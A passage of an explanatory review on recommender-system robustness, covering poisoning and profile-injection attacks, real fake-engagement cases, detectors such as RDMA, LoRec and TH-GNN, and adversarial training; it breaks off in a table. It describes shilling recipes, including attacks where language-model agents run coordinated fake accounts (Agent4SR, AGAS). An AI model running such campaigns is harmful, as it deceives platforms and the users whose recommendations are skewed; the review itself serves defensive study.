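# Robustness of recommender systems to manipulated and unusual user histories

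## How recommenders use histories, and the two ways a history can mislead them

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Online shops, video and music services, and social networks all use such software. Most recommender systems learn from users' interaction histories, which record the items each user has clicked, bought, watched or rated, often in chronological order. Collaborative filtering recommends items based on patterns across many users' histories rather than descriptions of the items. It assumes that two people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

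Anyone who can open an account can add to these records, which show what people did but not why. Some entries come from bots, accidental taps, or gifts bought for someone else. In this field, robustness is a recommender's ability to keep giving stable recommendations when part of its data is damaged. Damage to the data a model learns from can make the model wrong for many people at once. Damage to one person's history can also mislead a sound model when it uses that history to make recommendations. Whether this second problem can occur depends on how the recommender works.

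### From a matrix to a sequence

The user-item matrix is a table of user histories with a row for every user and a column for every item. A cell holds a rating, or just a 1 if the user bought or watched the item. For example, if a shopper named Ana has bought a tent, a sleeping bag, a camping stove, a headlamp and a water filter, in that order, Ana's row has a 1 in those five columns and is blank elsewhere. Almost all of the matrix is blank because no user interacts with more than a small fraction of a large catalogue. The recommender's task is to estimate which blanks would become purchases.

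Matrix factorisation, for years a standard way to do this, gives each user u a short list of numbers p_u (a vector) and each item i a vector q_i of the same length. The predicted score is the dot product p_u · q_i: multiply the two lists position by position and add up. With two numbers per vector, Ana might have (0.9, 0.1), a backpack (0.8, 0.1) and a frying pan (0.2, 0.9). The backpack scores 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73 and the frying pan 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27, so Ana sees the backpack. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training starts from random values and adjusts all of them to minimise

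L(D) = Σ ψ(f(u, i), r_ui)

Here D is the set of recorded interactions, the sum runs over D, f(u, i) is the predicted score, r_ui is what user u actually did with item i, and ψ measures the error. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), the main survey of the field, states the objective in this general form, which covers many models besides the dot product. When every filled cell is a 1, a model could fit the data perfectly by scoring everything 1, but those scores would be useless. Many systems therefore learn to score each purchased item above items the user has not interacted with. The best-known loss of this kind is Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR).

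Training on Ana's five purchases moves p_Ana towards the vectors of camping gear, and moves those item vectors a little towards p_Ana. The order of the purchases doesn't matter. After training, the system makes recommendations by looking up p_Ana, scoring the catalogue and showing the items with the highest scores. It no longer uses the five purchases, except perhaps to leave out things Ana already owns.

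A sequential recommender takes the ordered history itself as input and predicts the next item. *A Survey on Robust Sequential Recommendation* (2026) describes the usual way to train one. A window slides along each history, and the model learns to predict the last item in the window, the target, from the items before it. Ana's five purchases yield four training examples.

| Input | Target | Use |
|---|---|---|
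| tent | sleeping bag | training |
| tent, sleeping bag | camping stove | training |
| tent, sleeping bag, camping stove | headlamp | training |
| tent, sleeping bag, camping stove, headlamp | water filter | test |

Training adjusts the parameters so that, for each input x, the true next item v gets a high score f(x, v). The fourth pair is held out of training to check the result. When Ana next visits the shop, the model takes all five purchases as input, scores every item in the catalogue and returns the top few. If she then buys a sixth item, the next page can reflect that purchase without any change to the parameters. Many models of this type store nothing about Ana and get all their information about her from the request.

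Two sequential recommenders, SASRec and BERT4Rec, recur throughout the research. Both use self-attention, which computes how much weight to give each item in the history. SASRec works from left to right, so each position draws only on earlier items. BERT4Rec trains by hiding random items and predicting them from the items on both sides. Newer recommenders put the history into a large language model's prompt as text. *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that missing history can change both the ranking and its uncertainty score in these recommenders too.

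### Scoring a list

Suppose the recommender shows Ana five items, in this order: trekking poles, a water bottle, a camp chair, a map and a rain jacket. Ana then buys the water bottle, the rain jacket and a compass. The list has hits at ranks 2 and 5 but does not include the compass.

Hit Ratio at k is 1 if the top k items include at least one that the user chose, and 0 otherwise. Here Hit Ratio at 5 is 1. Recall at k is the share of the chosen items that are in the top k, so Recall at 5 is 2/3, or 0.667. Neither measure depends on the order of the top k items.

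NDCG at k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more credit to hits nearer the top of the list. A hit at rank r adds 1/log₂(r + 1) to the list's score, which is 1 at rank 1, 0.631 at rank 2 and 0.387 at rank 5. Ana's list has hits at ranks 2 and 5, so it scores 0.631 + 0.387 = 1.018. The best possible list would have her three purchases at ranks 1 to 3 and score 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. NDCG at 5 is Ana's score divided by the best possible score, or 0.478. Researchers compute each measure for every test user and report the average.

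Tests of sequential recommenders usually have a single right answer, like the water filter in the table. Hit Ratio and Recall are then equal, and NDCG is 1/log₂(r + 1), where r is the rank of the right answer, so it is 0.5 if the water filter comes third. An average Recall at 10 of 0.07 means that the true next item was in the top ten for 7% of test users. That can be a respectable result with a catalogue of thousands of items, though it looks low to a newcomer.

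Accuracy metrics can also fail to reveal an attack. If a manipulator pushes an item to ninth place in every user's list, the average user's Recall barely falls, yet the position may be worth a lot to the item's seller. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, therefore name two kinds of damage that researchers measure, the loss of accuracy and the change in rank of the targeted items. To measure the second, studies often reuse the Hit Ratio with the promoted item as the target, which gives the share of users who now find that item in their top k.

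### A change to the data and a change to the input

Training on the data D produces the parameters θ(D), and a model with parameters θ returns the list f(x; θ) for the history x.

Poisoning changes the training set from D to D + Δ, where Δ is the disturbance. Training then yields the parameters θ(D + Δ) instead of θ(D), so Ana's list changes from f(x; θ(D)) to f(x; θ(D + Δ)) even though her own history x is unchanged. The recommender uses the same new parameters for every other user, so the harm can reach people who have no connection to the false data. For example, if enough fake accounts pair tents with an unrelated gadget, the model learns to associate the gadget with camping equipment and recommends it to Ana.

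A change to Ana's history at inference time leaves the parameters θ fixed. Her history x becomes x′, and her list changes from f(x; θ) to f(x′; θ). Everyone else's recommendations stay the same. Restoring x brings back her old list immediately, whereas a poisoned model stays poisoned until somebody retrains or repairs it.

Zhang and colleagues define training-time robustness using a limit δ on the size of the disturbance and a tolerance ε. The recommender is robust if, for every disturbance Δ no larger than δ, the model trained on D + Δ performs within ε of the model trained on D when both are tested on the same data. An experiment can try only some of these disturbances, so even a good result can't show that a recommender meets the definition. That requires a proof, which the field calls a certificate.

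Poisoning is also harder than it looks in the notation. The false data have no effect until the victim trains on them together with the real data, so the attacker has to predict the outcome of a training run, usually without knowing the model or the rest of the data. Wang and colleagues add that fake activity costs money and has to pass for real. They distinguish targeted attacks, which promote or demote particular items, from untargeted ones, which aim to make all recommendations worse.

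The inference-time counterpart similarly requires f(x′; θ) to stay close to f(x; θ) for every x′ within a set distance of x, such as one replaced item. *A Survey on Robust Sequential Recommendation* gives a more demanding definition that covers both problems. It compares the real model, trained on imperfect data and given imperfect input, with a hypothetical model whose training data and input have both been corrected, and requires that no item's score differ by more than ε between the two. This definition captures what people want from a robust recommender, but nobody has the ideal corrector needed to measure the gap directly. Experimenters instead add artificial noise to recorded histories and observe the effect.

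*Quality-Aware Collaborative Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) tests the case in the definition, with fixed θ and changed x′. The researchers trained several models on the original data and then altered only the test histories, applying keep, delete and insert operations to the items in a ratio of 4:3:3. Every model did significantly worse, although this is a heavy alteration, since only four operations in ten leave an item unchanged. *Intent-Guided Reasoning for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) reports a milder test, in which 20% of the interactions were randomly perturbed. SASRec's recall at 10 fell from 0.0708 to 0.0576 on a dataset of toy purchases (a relative loss of 18.6%) and from 0.0517 to 0.0454 on one of musical instruments (12.2%).

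In *Disagreement as Signals* (2026), the researchers added one item to each user's history, dropping the oldest item where the history would otherwise have grown too long. A language model chose the new item to be related in meaning to the history. Even this one plausible item could cause an outsized shift in a small subset of the recommender's attention heads, the parallel units that compute the weights, and so distort the predictions. A defence that looks only for items that seem out of place may therefore miss it.

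### Malicious, accidental and merely unusual histories

The notation is silent on where Δ or x′ came from. Three sorts of cause matter in practice.

Malicious changes come from an attacker with a goal, who may run fake accounts, which add new histories to the training data, or tamper with a real user's history, which the field calls profile pollution. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers studying attacks generally assume attackers have limited power to alter real users' past behaviour, which is one reason fake accounts dominate the older literature.

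Histories can also contain misleading entries that no attacker planted. *A Survey on Robust Sequential Recommendation* cites studies that found 4.7% to 6.3% of clicks to be accidental, with more of them on phones than on desktop computers. Gifts are bought deliberately but reflect somebody else's taste. *RobustExplain* (2026) lists shared accounts and delayed logging among other causes. Autoplay can fill a history with videos that nobody selected. According to the survey, randomness and context alone make 5% to 13% of input-target pairs in popular benchmark datasets unreliable. The "clean" data D in the definitions is therefore a simplification, because real training sets contain some Δ before any attack.

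A merely unusual history contains no error. Someone who buys climbing rope and opera recordings may love both. But the training data contained few or no such combinations, and the model may predict poorly for out-of-distribution histories (histories unlike the training data). This x′ has no original x to restore, and deleting the opera recordings would make the recommendations worse. The same is true when a whole population's habits change, for instance at a holiday. Such a difference between the data in use and the training data is called distribution shift, whether or not anyone intended it.

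These cases are hard, and sometimes impossible, to tell apart from the record alone. A person can correct a mislabelled image, but a film in a viewing history has no correct label to supply, and psychological studies cited in the 2026 survey suggest that people are often unsure of their own past motives. How often two items appear together is also a poor guide. Related items may seldom appear together because one of them is obscure, while unrelated items may often appear together because a shop discounted both in the same week.

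### Which models a changed history can reach

If somebody replaces the headlamp in Ana's history with a doll's house, a sequential recommender takes the altered list as input on her next visit and may begin to show toys. Basic matrix factorisation does not react until its next update, because its score, p_Ana · q_i, does not use the history directly and p_Ana stays fixed between updates. At that update the doll's house becomes part of the training data D, so a changed history affects this model only as a small change to D.

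Zhang and colleagues review papers from 2010 to 2025 and limit their discussion to training-time disturbance. Their reason is that some approaches, including collaborative filtering, cannot make inferences for new users and items until someone explicitly updates the model, so most robustness research has dealt with training.

The reasoning holds for basic matrix factorisation but not for all collaborative filtering. An older item-based method computes in advance a table of which items tend to go together, then matches the user's current history against it. This method learns only from other people's behaviour, yet it responds to a new purchase immediately. Matrix factorisation also allows a partial update, in which a platform holds the item vectors fixed and recomputes only p_Ana from her latest purchases. A false entry then affects only Ana, much as it would in a sequential model. The effect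 of a changed history therefore depends on what the system recomputes and how soon.

Sequential recommenders are open to both problems because they learn from everyone's histories and then use one person's history again for each recommendation. A single false entry can misdirect Ana's own list immediately and, after the next round of training, slightly change the parameters that serve everybody. Large platforms rely heavily on recent behaviour. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more TikTok's For You feed recommends similar content. TikTok can still contest the Commission's findings, which concern harm to users and not manipulation by outsiders, but a false entry would exploit the same mechanism.

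### Manipulation outside the laboratory

Fake engagement is an ordinary commercial product. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has been buying it since 2019 to test how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest test. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the centre spent about €252 between September and November 2025 and received more than 100,000 fake engagements from over 30,000 inauthentic accounts, across seven platforms including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X. Four weeks later, most of the accounts and engagements were still in place on most of the platforms.

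In its 2021–2022 round, NATO StratCom COE paid €279 for 114,061 fake engagements, of which 93,009 were views, and more than 96% of the engagements were still online after four weeks. Both purchases cost roughly €2.50 per thousand engagements, though the mix of views, likes and comments may have differed. The experiments show that a large Δ is cheap to buy and often stays in the data, but they did not measure whether the fake activity changed anyone's recommendations.

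A US criminal case gives an idea of how many false listening histories one operator can generate. On 6 October 2026 a federal court sentenced Michael Smith of North Carolina to 18 months in prison after he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Smith had used bots to stream songs, most of them generated by AI, from 2017 to 2024. He ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time and collected more than $8 million (Compton, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, 2026). In one month of 2023 the bots produced 80.9 million streams (WSOC TV, *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme*, 2026). Smith was after royalties, not recommendations, so the case provides little evidence of how the false histories affected what other listeners heard next.

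The case most directly relevant to recommendation is still unresolved. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election of November 2024 after Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, won the first round with a sudden surge of visibility on TikTok. VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that the surge seemed to come from "coordinated manipulation of the recommendation algorithm". Romania Insider's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* quotes this judgment. VIGINUM reported that networks of accounts posted videos and comments in bulk with chosen hashtags and keywords, and that influencers took disguised payments. Some of these tactics work through the content of posts rather than through interaction histories, and the public evidence does not separate the two.

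In December 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok that focuses partly on the platform's recommender systems and the risk of coordinated inauthentic manipulation of them (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*). Hodea (2026) reports in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* that the investigation was still open in October 2026, with no finding against the company.

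In all three cases the manipulators used accounts that they controlled or paid for. None of the cases is known to have involved altering a real person's history to change what that person saw. The evidence for that threat comes mainly from researchers' experiments.

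## Finding fake accounts and reducing their weight: from rating statistics to LoRec

The oldest defence against fake accounts is to find them and keep them out of the training data. This works only if fake histories differ from genuine ones. Early detectors had many differences to use, because the first attacks that researchers studied followed simple rules.

### What a fake history contains

Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, divides a fake account's history into parts. The target is the item that the attacker wants to promote or demote. Filler items make the account look like an ordinary customer's. Some attacks also include a few selected items that tie the account to a particular audience. The rest of the catalogue stays unrated.

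In a random attack, the filler ratings scatter around the average of all ratings on the site. This takes almost no knowledge but isn't very good at promoting an item. In an average attack, each filler rating is close to that item's average, which works better but requires the attacker to know or guess many averages. A bandwagon attack keeps the random filler and adds top ratings for a few bestsellers, which are easy to identify. Because many customers have rated the bestsellers, the fake account resembles many of them at once. Williams reports that this works nearly as well as the average attack against recommenders that compare users directly.

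In a small example from the same study, a bookshop predicts a reader's rating of a book from the single most similar customer, who gave the book 2 out of 5. An attacker then adds three fake accounts. One of them happens to match the reader's other ratings perfectly, so the prediction jumps to 5. The attack works the same way on real systems, but it needs more accounts because those systems draw on many more customers.

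### Two statistics for catching them

Rating Deviation from Mean Agreement (RDMA) measures how far an account's ratings are from everyone else's, with extra weight on rarely rated items:

RDMA_u = (1/N_u) Σ |r_ui − r̄_i| / n_i

The sum runs over the N_u items that user u has rated. For each item i, r_ui is the user's rating, r̄_i is the average rating and n_i is the number of ratings. Dividing by n_i gives more weight to items with few ratings, which are attractive targets because a few more ratings can change their average a lot.

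Suppose the camping shop from the previous section lets customers rate items from 1 to 5. Ana has rated four items. A fake account has rated three of those items and given a 5 to a gadget whose other ratings are 1, 1, 1 and 2.

| Item | Average rating | Number of ratings | Ana's rating | Ana's term | Fake rating | Fake account's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 4.5 | 200 | 5 | 0.0025 | 4 | 0.0025 |
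| Camping stove | 4.0 | 100 | 3 | 0.0100 | 3 | 0.0100 |
| Headlamp | 3.5 | 50 | 4 | 0.0100 | 3 | 0.0100 |
| Water filter | 4.0 | 40 | 5 | 0.0250 | – | – |
| Gadget | 2.0 | 5 | – | – | 5 | 0.6000 |

Ana's terms add up to 0.0475, so her RDMA is 0.0475/4 = 0.012. The fake account's terms add up to 0.6225, nearly all of it from the gadget, so its RDMA is 0.6225/4 = 0.156, about thirteen times Ana's.

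But this contrast depends on the attack being tiny. If fifty fake accounts each give the gadget a 5, it has 54 ratings with an average of 4.72, and its term drops to 0.28/54, or about 0.005. If the accounts vary their filler ratings enough to leave the other averages unchanged, each account scores 0.007, which is less than Ana's score.

A crowd of fake accounts may leave a different trace, because accounts made from one recipe tend to resemble each other. Degree of Similarity with Top Neighbours, or DegSim, measures this:

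DegSim_u = (1/k) Σ W_uv

Here the sum runs over the k users v who are most similar to u. W_uv is the Pearson correlation between the two users' ratings, which is 1 if their ratings rise and fall together exactly and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. Williams expects fake accounts to be unusually similar to their 25 nearest neighbours, but Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that attackers typically have lower DegSim values. Both seem possible, because copies of one template correlate with each other, while accounts with independent random filler may correlate with nobody. A detector therefore has to learn from examples whether high or low values are suspicious, and what it learns may not apply to another attack.

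Williams fed statistics like these into a classifier. The data were film ratings, which Williams assumed were free of attacks, plus simulated fake accounts. With general-purpose statistics, the classifier confused fake accounts with genuine but eccentric customers, especially when an account had few ratings. Williams therefore added features tailored to each known attack. The reasoning was that the known attack patterns are the effective ones, so an attacker who avoids them needs more accounts for the same result, and a large attack shows up in other ways, such as a burst of identical ratings.

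### Attacks that imitate real users

That argument fails if an attack can be both effective and inconspicuous, and later attacks came closer to being both. AUSH, from 2020, trains two neural networks against each other. One generates fake rating histories and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so training removes the differences that a statistic would detect. Other optimised attacks don't have to follow a fixed template. They train a stand-in for the victim's recommender and use it to choose the fake interactions that most help the target item.

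*TH-GNN* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) measured how much less effective rating statistics have become at detecting fake accounts. One of its baselines was a classifier that used rating deviation, profile length and similar features, scored by F1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) and recall (the share of fake accounts flagged), and is at most 1. Averaged over four datasets, the classifier's F1 was 0.85 against random attacks, 0.82 against bandwagon, 0.75 against AUSH and 0.68 against accounts written by a language-model agent.

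RDMA cannot distinguish between users at all when the data are clicks. Every recorded value is 1, so every average is also 1 and every user's RDMA is zero. Sequential recommenders usually learn from such data, so a detector for them needs other evidence.

### Deleting an account or reducing its weight

Once a detector has scored the accounts, the simplest response is to delete every account above some threshold before training. A lower threshold catches more fakes and deletes more genuine customers. The alternative is to keep everyone and multiply each user's part of the training loss by a weight:

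L = Σ w_u L_u

The weight w_u is close to 0 for a suspicious user. Deleting suspicious users is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1.

When a real customer is mistaken for a fake one and deleted from the training data, the damage depends on the recommender. Basic matrix factorisation cannot make recommendations for that customer, whereas a sequential recommender still can, though it has learned nothing from what was unusual about their history.

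GraphRfi, from 2020, trains a recommender and a detector together and gives users soft weights. It assumes that genuine users are fairly predictable, so it lowers a user's weight when their behaviour differs greatly from the recommender's predictions. An attacker can exploit this assumption by generating fake behaviour from a recommender's predictions, as an optimised attack called DP does.

### How LoRec estimates suspicion

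*LoRec* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies soft weighting to sequential recommenders. It trains a detector on one kind of fake account and uses a large language model's general knowledge to extend the detector to kinds that were not in its training data.

LoRec adds a detector, called a calibrator, to an ordinary recommender such as SASRec. For each position in a user's history, the calibrator takes the item's vector and the vector the recommender predicts for the next item. A self-attention layer condenses these into one vector r_u for the whole history. A small neural network then turns r_u into a suspicion score p_u between 0 and 1.

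Separately, LoRec gives Llama 2, a language model from Meta, the user's history as a list of item descriptions, such as titles and categories, and asks it how likely the user is to be a fraudster. It converts the model's output into a vector l_u rather than a yes-or-no answer. Training then pulls r_u towards l_u, so that the calibrator's assessment of a user reflects both the language model's output and the labelled examples.

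The calibrator's loss has three parts:

L_cal = L_F + λ₁ L_ER + λ₂ L_LLM

L_F = −(1/|A|) Σ_A log p_u − (1/|U|) Σ_U log(1 − p_u)

L_ER = −(1/|U|) Σ_U [log p_u + log(1 − p_u)]

L_LLM = −(1/|U ∪ A|) Σ_{U ∪ A} sim(l_u, r_u)

A is a set of known fake accounts, U is the set of users in the platform's data, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the second and third parts. L_F is low when the known fakes score close to 1 and the platform's users score close to 0. Some of those users may be undetected fakes wrongly labelled 0, so L_ER penalises scores very close to 0 or 1. (The paper prints this term without the leading minus sign, which would reward extreme scores, the opposite of its stated purpose.) In L_LLM, sim is cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction.

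### How LoRec sets the weights

At intervals during training, LoRec compares each user's score with the average score of all users. A user above the average loses one point from a running total ξ_u. Everybody else gains a fraction of a point, equal to the number of users above the average divided by the number at or below it. The weight is

w_u = σ(ξ_u) / σ(ξ₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and ξ₀ is the total that everyone starts with, so every weight begins at 1.

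If 1,000 users start with a total of 0 and 200 of them are above the average at each update, those 200 each lose 1 point and the other 800 each gain 0.25. After three updates, a user who was above the average every time has a total of −3 and a weight of 0.09. A user who was above it once has a weight of 0.76, and one who was never above it has a weight of 1.36. A single bad score therefore lowers a user's weight only a little, and later updates can make up for it.

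The recommender's loss multiplies each user's contribution by this weight:

L_RS = −Σ_u w_u Σ_i [log σ(e_(i+1) · e′_i) + Σ_j log(1 − σ(e_j · e′_i))]

Here e′_i is the recommender's prediction after the first i items, e_(i+1) is the vector of the item the user chose next, and j runs over items not in the history so far. The first logarithm rewards a high score for the real next item, and the second rewards low scores for the others.

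Using the average as the threshold looks crude, but it comes with a proof. Suppose that genuine users' scores bunch near 0 with a long tail of higher values, while the fakes' scores are symmetrical or have their tail on the low side. In the first kind of distribution the mean is above the median, so fewer than half of genuine users exceed even their own mean. At least half of the fakes exceed theirs or equal it. The overall average is somewhere between the two means, so the share α of genuine users above it must be smaller than the share β of fakes. With γ fakes per genuine user, the average fake's total changes at each update by

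(α − β) / (1 + γ − α − γβ)

which is negative. For α = 0.2, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.01, the average fake loses 0.62 points per update, while the average genuine user gains 0.006.

The proof covers only averages, though. In this example, a fifth of genuine users are above the threshold at any one update. If the same people are above it every time, as people with rare tastes might be, they lose weight as fast as a persistent fake account. Some users will always score above the average, so LoRec reduces some users' weight even when there is no attack.

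### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The LoRec experiments used two sets of Amazon reviews, Games (61,521 users) and Arts (71,364 users), and MIND, a news dataset with 152,909 users. The attack budget was 1%, with five items to promote. These items were so unpopular that none appeared in any user's top 50 before the attack.

All the known fakes in A were bandwagon accounts, so random attacks and two optimised attacks, DP and Rev, were new to the calibrator. Rev, which calculates how changes to the fake data would alter the trained model, needed too much memory to run on Arts and MIND.

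The comparison included GraphRfi, APR (a form of adversarial training) and LLM4Dec, a reduced version of LoRec that scores users from the language model's vector alone. SASRec was the recommender. The table gives the percentage of genuine users who had a promoted item in their top 50, averaged over the five promoted items, so lower is better.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | GraphRfi | APR | LLM4Dec | LoRec |
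|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, bandwagon (known) | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.756 | 0.235 | 0.105 |
| Games, random | 0.889 | 0.819 | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.068 |
| Games, DP | 0.458 | 0.506 | 0.449 | 0.319 | 0.103 |
| Games, Rev | 0.858 | 0.950 | 0.362 | 0.432 | 0.080 |
| Arts, bandwagon (known) | 4.078 | 3.542 | 3.762 | 0.679 | 0.436 |
| Arts, random | 5.646 | 5.331 | 5.331 | 1.338 | 0.576 |
| Arts, DP | 1.978 | 1.814 | 1.943 | 0.790 | 0.440 |
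| MIND, bandwagon (known) | 0.259 | 0.206 | 0.256 | 0.219 | 0.012 |
| MIND, random | 0.215 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| MIND, DP | 0.099 | 0.123 | 0.082 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

LoRec did best in every row. It cut the promoted items' exposure by 88% to 95% on the bandwagon attack, which was included in its training, and by 78% to 98% on attacks that were not. The reduction was noticeably smaller only for DP on the two Amazon datasets. Absolute exposure was small throughout. In the first row, an average promoted item reached about 560 Games users without a defence and about 65 with LoRec.

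GraphRfi shows the problem LoRec was meant to fix. It had the same bandwagon examples, yet it did slightly worse than no defence against DP and Rev on Games. Those two differences are within the variation between runs, but the difference for DP on MIND is larger than that variation.

The language model seems to contribute to LoRec's protection. LLM4Dec beat most of the older defences by itself, and removing the language model from LoRec weakened the defence more against DP than against bandwagon, where the labelled examples already contained most of the information the calibrator needed. Larger versions of Llama 2 generally gave better protection. LoRec also protected other recommenders. With GRU4Rec, an older sequential model, it reduced the exposure a bandwagon attack achieved on Arts from 7.0% to 0.36%.

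Zhang and colleagues found that LoRec caused almost no loss of accuracy on MIND, the only dataset for which their paper gives these figures. The Hit Ratio at 10 was 11.29% for plain SASRec on clean data and 11.33% with LoRec added. Adding APR instead reduced it to 10.25%.

These results have two limitations. LoRec was given labelled fake accounts equal to 10% of the user base, and a platform would have to simulate or collect these. More importantly, the attackers knew nothing about the system they were attacking. An attacker who knew that a language model would process the item titles could try using another language model to assemble a history that the first would treat as plausible.

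### Agents as fake users

By 2026, attack researchers were using language models to create fake accounts. In the Agent4SR attack, a language-model agent invents a persona, reviews ten to twenty plausible items that fit it, and gives the target item the highest rating. Swarup and colleagues designed TH-GNN to detect such accounts. Because no single account looks odd, the detector combines evidence from connections, text and timing.

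TH-GNN represents a platform as a graph whose nodes are users, reviews and items. Timestamped links join each user to the reviews they wrote and the items they rated. A neural network computes a vector for each user from the neighbouring nodes, with separate parameters for each type of node and link. A link's timestamp affects how much weight the neighbour gets. TH-GNN combines the user's vector with vectors for the text of the user's reviews and of the items reviewed, and with a summary of the time gaps between successive reviews. It then outputs a probability that the account is fake and flags the account if that probability is above 0.5.

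The tests used film ratings, two Amazon datasets and Yelp, with five kinds of attack. Fake accounts made up 0.5%, 1% or 5% of users. TH-GNN had an average F1 of 0.870 overall and 0.825 on Agent4SR. The next best method on Agent4SR, SemanticShield, scored 0.716. It looks for review text that is far from the average genuine user's.

The researchers then deleted the flagged accounts and trained LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, on the remaining data. On the film ratings, the most damaging attack had lowered NDCG at 10 from 0.224 to 0.170. Filtering with TH-GNN raised it to 0.219, and filtering with the simple statistical classifier raised it to 0.210. The attacker's real aim is to get the promoted items recommended, but the researchers did not report how often this still happened.

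The detection scores also need careful interpretation because fake accounts are rare. At the 1% rate, TH-GNN caught 89.6% of fakes with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. If the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine users flagged, as it normally is, then a platform with 1,000 genuine users and 10 fakes would correctly flag 9 accounts and wrongly flag 41. Its F1 would be about 0.30, not the 0.872 reported at the 1% rate. The published figures are consistent only if the test had roughly four genuine users for every fake. Deleting 41 customers to remove 9 fakes is a poor trade, which is a good reason to give suspicious accounts soft weights instead of deleting them.

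Timing was the most useful clue. Removing it lowered F1 at the 1% rate from 0.872 to 0.821, a bigger drop than removing the text caused. But the researchers chose when their simulated accounts would act, and a real attacker can choose a different schedule. The fake accounts would also have been easy to spot from the length of their histories if they came close to their limit of 10% of the catalogue. For Amazon-Books, that limit is 15,200 books, while the average genuine user there had reviewed about nine.

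A month after TH-GNN, *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) introduced AGAS, an attack that runs fake accounts as a group. A coordinating agent directs the other agents over several rounds. Some accounts promote the target, while others behave like ordinary customers or do nothing. The coordinator has no access to the recommender's parameters and changes the plan based on how the platform responds, as far as that is visible from the accounts.

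On a small film dataset with a matrix factorisation model, AGAS put an unpopular target in the top ten recommendations of 4.0% of genuine test users, compared with 1.36% for the best earlier attack and 0.18% without an attack. AGAS was less effective on other datasets, reaching 1.6% on Amazon reviews, for example, with the same kind of model. In one comparison, the attack reached 4.2% of users when it used Claude Opus 4.5 as its language model and 2.2% when it used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, so better language models will probably make such attacks more effective.

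Nguyen and colleagues also ran five existing detectors, two of them designed to find groups of colluding accounts. The detectors' F1 ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 against three earlier attacks across five datasets, but from 0.29 to 0.35 against AGAS. These tests don't use realistic proportions of fake accounts either. The accuracy, precision and recall reported for AGAS are possible only if the test data contained about as many fakes as genuine users, whereas fakes made up 0.5% to 3% of the population in the attack experiments. The same detectors would have even lower precision if the large majority of users were genuine.

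Neither TH-GNN nor LoRec was among the five detectors, and the recommenders that AGAS attacked were not sequential, so it is unknown how well either defence would work against AGAS. AGAS accounts avoid acting in step, which could weaken the timing clue that helped TH-GNN most, but TH-GNN also uses review text, which the AGAS experiments did not include.

TH-GNN has not been tested against an attacker that adapts to it. The five attacks used to test it were fixed in advance, and Swarup and colleagues leave attacks on the timing signal to future work. LoRec has not been tested against an adaptive attacker either. AGAS adapts to general signs that a platform is suppressing its accounts, but not to a particular detector's scores. A stricter test would let attackers redesign their accounts after seeing how the detector scored them, then retrain the detector on the new accounts and repeat. Even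 then, only a certificate could cover untried attacks, and only up to a set number of fake accounts.

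## Training against simulated disturbance: APR and VAT

Adversarial training leaves every account in the data and trains the model to tolerate small disturbances, choosing at each step the disturbance that does the most damage. Unlike LoRec and TH-GNN, it doesn't need to tell fake accounts from genuine ones. In most of this research, the disturbance changes the model's parameters, which in matrix factorisation are the user and item vectors, rather than the data.

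### From BPR to APR

Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) trains on triples, each made up of a user u, an item i that the user chose, and an item j picked at random from those the user did not choose. For matrix factorisation the loss is

L(Θ) = −Σ ln σ(p_u · q_i − p_u · q_j)

where Θ stands for all the vectors together and σ is the function that LoRec uses for its weights. In practice there is also a small penalty on long vectors. The loss falls as the chosen item's lead over the other item grows. In the earlier example, Ana's score was 0.73 for the backpack and 0.27 for the frying pan. If she buys the backpack, its lead is 0.46 and the triple's loss is −ln σ(0.46) = 0.489.

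A model can rank Ana's purchases correctly and still be fragile. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Recommendation*, report that He, He and colleagues (2018) added noise to a matrix factorisation model trained with BPR. Random noise made its recommendations worse, and noise designed to do damage made them worse still. He and colleagues' remedy was Adversarial Personalised Ranking (APR), which minimises

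L_APR(Θ) = L(Θ) + λ L(Θ + Δ), where Δ maximises L(Θ + Δ) subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term is the ordinary BPR loss. The second, weighted by λ, is the same loss under the worst disturbance Δ of size ε or less. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) calls the second term the adversarial regulariser. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) describes the training as a min-max game in which one player adjusts Θ to lower the loss and the other adjusts Δ to raise it.

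Finding the exact worst Δ would take too long, so APR approximates it with a single step. It computes the gradient Γ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and sets Δ = ε Γ/‖Γ‖. With ε = 0.3, the disturbance for Ana's triple is as follows.

| Vector | Before | Disturbance | After |
|---|---|---|---|
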